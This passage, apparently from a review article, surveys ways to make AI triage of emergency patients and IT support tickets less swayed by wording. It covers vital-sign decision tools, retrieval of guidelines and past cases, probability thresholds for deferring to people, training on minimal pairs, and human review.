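The studies of TickIt and other ticket systems didn't measure how much such checks reduce the effect of urgent wording, though the logic is convincing. Records can also mislead. If monitoring software doesn't cover a service, it will show no fault there, so a lack of alarms alone shouldn't lower a ticket's priority. In the ChatGPT Health test, the crisis banner disappeared when one suicidal patient's vignette included normal laboratory results.

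Emergency departments already measure vital signs, which don't depend on wording. Taylor and colleagues evaluated a decision-support tool that uses them, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The tool uses machine-learning models trained for each hospital and doesn't need an LLM to read a patient's story. The models use the patient's age, sex, vital signs, means of arrival, chief complaint and current medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission to hospital. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 when the risk of either of the first two outcomes is high, and uses the chance of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the suggested level and the reasons for it within seconds, then decides.

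After three US emergency departments introduced the tool, the share of patients assigned to triage levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. Some of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Whether the tool pays for itself depends heavily on how the cost of extra visits is counted. For a crowded department that became 5% more efficient, the break-even price was $66.02 per visit if most costs stay fixed, but $4.69 if each extra visit costs as much as the average one.

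These figures measure efficiency. A pleading tone has no obvious way to affect the models, but other cues do. Means of arrival can indirectly indicate race, as in the gpt-4o-mini study, and a list of medical problems can include a psychiatric diagnosis.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They found that AI models rank adult emergency patients by risk fairly well, but that this doesn't establish that using them improves patients' outcomes. Few of the models had been adequately tested outside the setting where they were developed.

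### Retrieving guidelines and past cases

Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, so a model can apply a written rule instead of relying on what it learned in training. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested this on 236 emergency visits in Hong Kong. Their system summarises the nurse's note, selects up to two sections of the local triage guidelines and finds similar patients among 3,000 other visits. DeepSeek-V3 then makes a provisional recommendation from each source and reconciles them. The process takes about a minute per case.

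Retrieval raised QWK from 0.801 to 0.902, about the same as the agreement between two senior nurses (0.887). When the researchers grouped the five levels into three bands, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%.

Without retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 under-triaged four urgent patients by putting them in the non-urgent band. With retrieval, it under-triaged three patients, but these needed immediate care and it put them in the urgent band, where the typical wait is about 32 minutes.

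This is good evidence of better accuracy, but retrieval could increase or reduce the effect of wording. The summary might remove a frightened or dismissive tone, and the guidelines direct attention to clinical findings. But the past cases include the levels that nurses gave them, so if those nurses tended to give frequent visitors lower priority, the model could learn to do the same. The prompt also lets DeepSeek-V3 treat "social circumstances" as a reason to raise or lower the level.

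Wong and Wong built one version of their system that retrieves only guidelines and another that retrieves only past cases. Running minimal pairs through both would show whether either source makes cue effects larger.

### Using probabilities to decide and to defer

An LLM's triage level doesn't show how close the decision was. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, therefore asked models separately for the probability that a patient needs emergency care. A hospital can then state how much worse it considers a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. If it is R times as bad and the probability is p, referring the patient is the better choice when

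p × R > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + R)

With R = 5 the threshold is about 17%, and with R = 10 it is about 9%.

The researchers applied this idea to the ChatGPT Health vignettes. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service at the time, usually gave emergencies higher probabilities than other cases. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But the clear emergencies in this analysis come from only two scenarios, and stating how much worse a missed emergency is had little effect on some models when they ran without reasoning.

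A better threshold doesn't make the probability estimate less sensitive to wording. Suppose a relative's reassuring remark lowers the estimate for one patient from 20% to 12%, and for another from 11% to 7%. At R = 5, the first patient loses a referral because of the remark. At R = 10, the threshold is lower, so the first patient gets a referral either way, but the second loses one because of the remark.

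A system can also use probabilities to choose which cases to send to a stronger model or a person. This suits decision models, a new type of model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one called Jev at 135 points in patients' cases. At 37 of these points, the correct response was to request more information before recommending care. The table shows how often Jev identified this.

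| Question put to Jev | Missing information recognised, of 37 | Unnecessary requests, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among three levels of care and "ask for more information" | 3 | 1 |
| Is the information sufficient? | 36 | 54 |
| Is the information sufficient? (stricter threshold, tuned on other cases) | 26 | 15 |

Asking the separate question caught nearly every gap, but it would have delayed more than half of the patients whose information was complete. Rewording a closely matched version of that question changed 15 of the 135 answers, while repeating it unchanged changed only one, so the developer's phrasing is also a source of instability. The study didn't vary the patients' wording.

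Deferral works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In one set-up in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), Jev's average confidence was 0.85 on correct answers and 0.70 on wrong ones. For the general model Gemma 4 12B, the averages were 0.98 and 0.93, which makes a useful threshold hard to set. The separate confidence score that decision models return is no extra help because, according to Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), it is just the highest probability on a different scale.

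Escalating only the cases a model is uncertain about can miss errors caused by shortcuts, because the model can make those errors with high confidence. If it gives an urgent but calmly worded payroll ticket a 96% probability of being low priority, the ticket will stay in the backlog. A more direct safeguard would be to have the model also prioritize a neutral paraphrase of each ticket, and to escalate the ticket if the two priorities differ. That would roughly double the cost of running the model.

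Deferring uncertain answers to people can also create a lot of work. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) reports 99.3% accuracy when a person checked every answer below a set probability, which was 40% of the answers. At any threshold of 0.8 or higher, at least 89% of the reports contained an answer that a person had to check. A ticket system that extracts many fields could have the same problem. *Osler* (2026) reports a better trade-off on clinical documents, with 98.2% accuracy after sending the least confident 20% of items to people, but neither result is about triage.

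Telling a model to consider its uncertainty may not work. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) found that models often failed to escalate simulated healthcare tasks when they should have, and that instructions about uncertainty could backfire.

### Training on minimal pairs

Training on minimal pairs tries to remove the shortcut from the model itself. The developer shows the model both versions of a case with the same correct level, and adds a penalty when its answers differ:

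loss = error on version 1 + error on version 2 + λ × difference between the two answers

Training reduces this loss, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. If λ is too high, the model can reduce its loss by giving every case nearly the same level. The training set therefore also needs pairs in which a decisive fact changes the correct level.

Aljohani and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases in general, which is the closest measured result to training on minimal pairs. They found evidence of smaller cue effects after the training, but this doesn't show how much minimal pairs would add.

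The main drawback is the expert time needed to confirm that each edit leaves severity unchanged. Using old ticket priorities as the correct answers would take less time, but it could teach the model the same exaggeration the pairs are meant to remove. A model might also learn to ignore "URGENT!!!" but still react to "time-critical". Developers can check for this by keeping some phrases out of the training pairs and using them only in the audit.

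### Human review

The value of human review depends on whether reviewers correct the model's rating or adopt it. Suppose a system rates 900 of 1,000 tickets correctly. If reviewers fix 20 of the 100 errors but wrongly change 45 correct ratings, the number of errors rises to 125.

An experiment could directly measure how often reviewers adopt a suggested priority. All reviewers would read the same plain version of the logo ticket, but half would see a suggested priority of P5 and the other half P3. If the second group chose P3 more often, the suggestion would be the cause, since the wording was identical. Some reviewers could also rate the ticket before seeing any suggestion, to show what they would choose on their own.

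Neither available study measured whether human review reduces the effect of wording. Nurses using the tool that Levin and colleagues describe could reject its suggestions. The large shift towards levels 4 and 5 suggests that they often followed them, but it doesn't show whether they caught the tool's mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study of more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits, in which combining the nurses' predictions with a model's forecasts of hospital admission didn't significantly improve accuracy. This gives some reason to doubt that human input always helps, but forecasting admission isn't the same as correcting a triage level. Reviewers who read the original text can also react to its tone.

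Reviewing only escalated tickets, as with TickIt, misses serious faults that the system did not escalate. A random check of low-priority tickets could catch them, but if one in a hundred is serious, staff would have to read about a hundred to find each one. Starting with low-priority tickets that have repeated errors in their logs would probably find the payroll backups much sooner.
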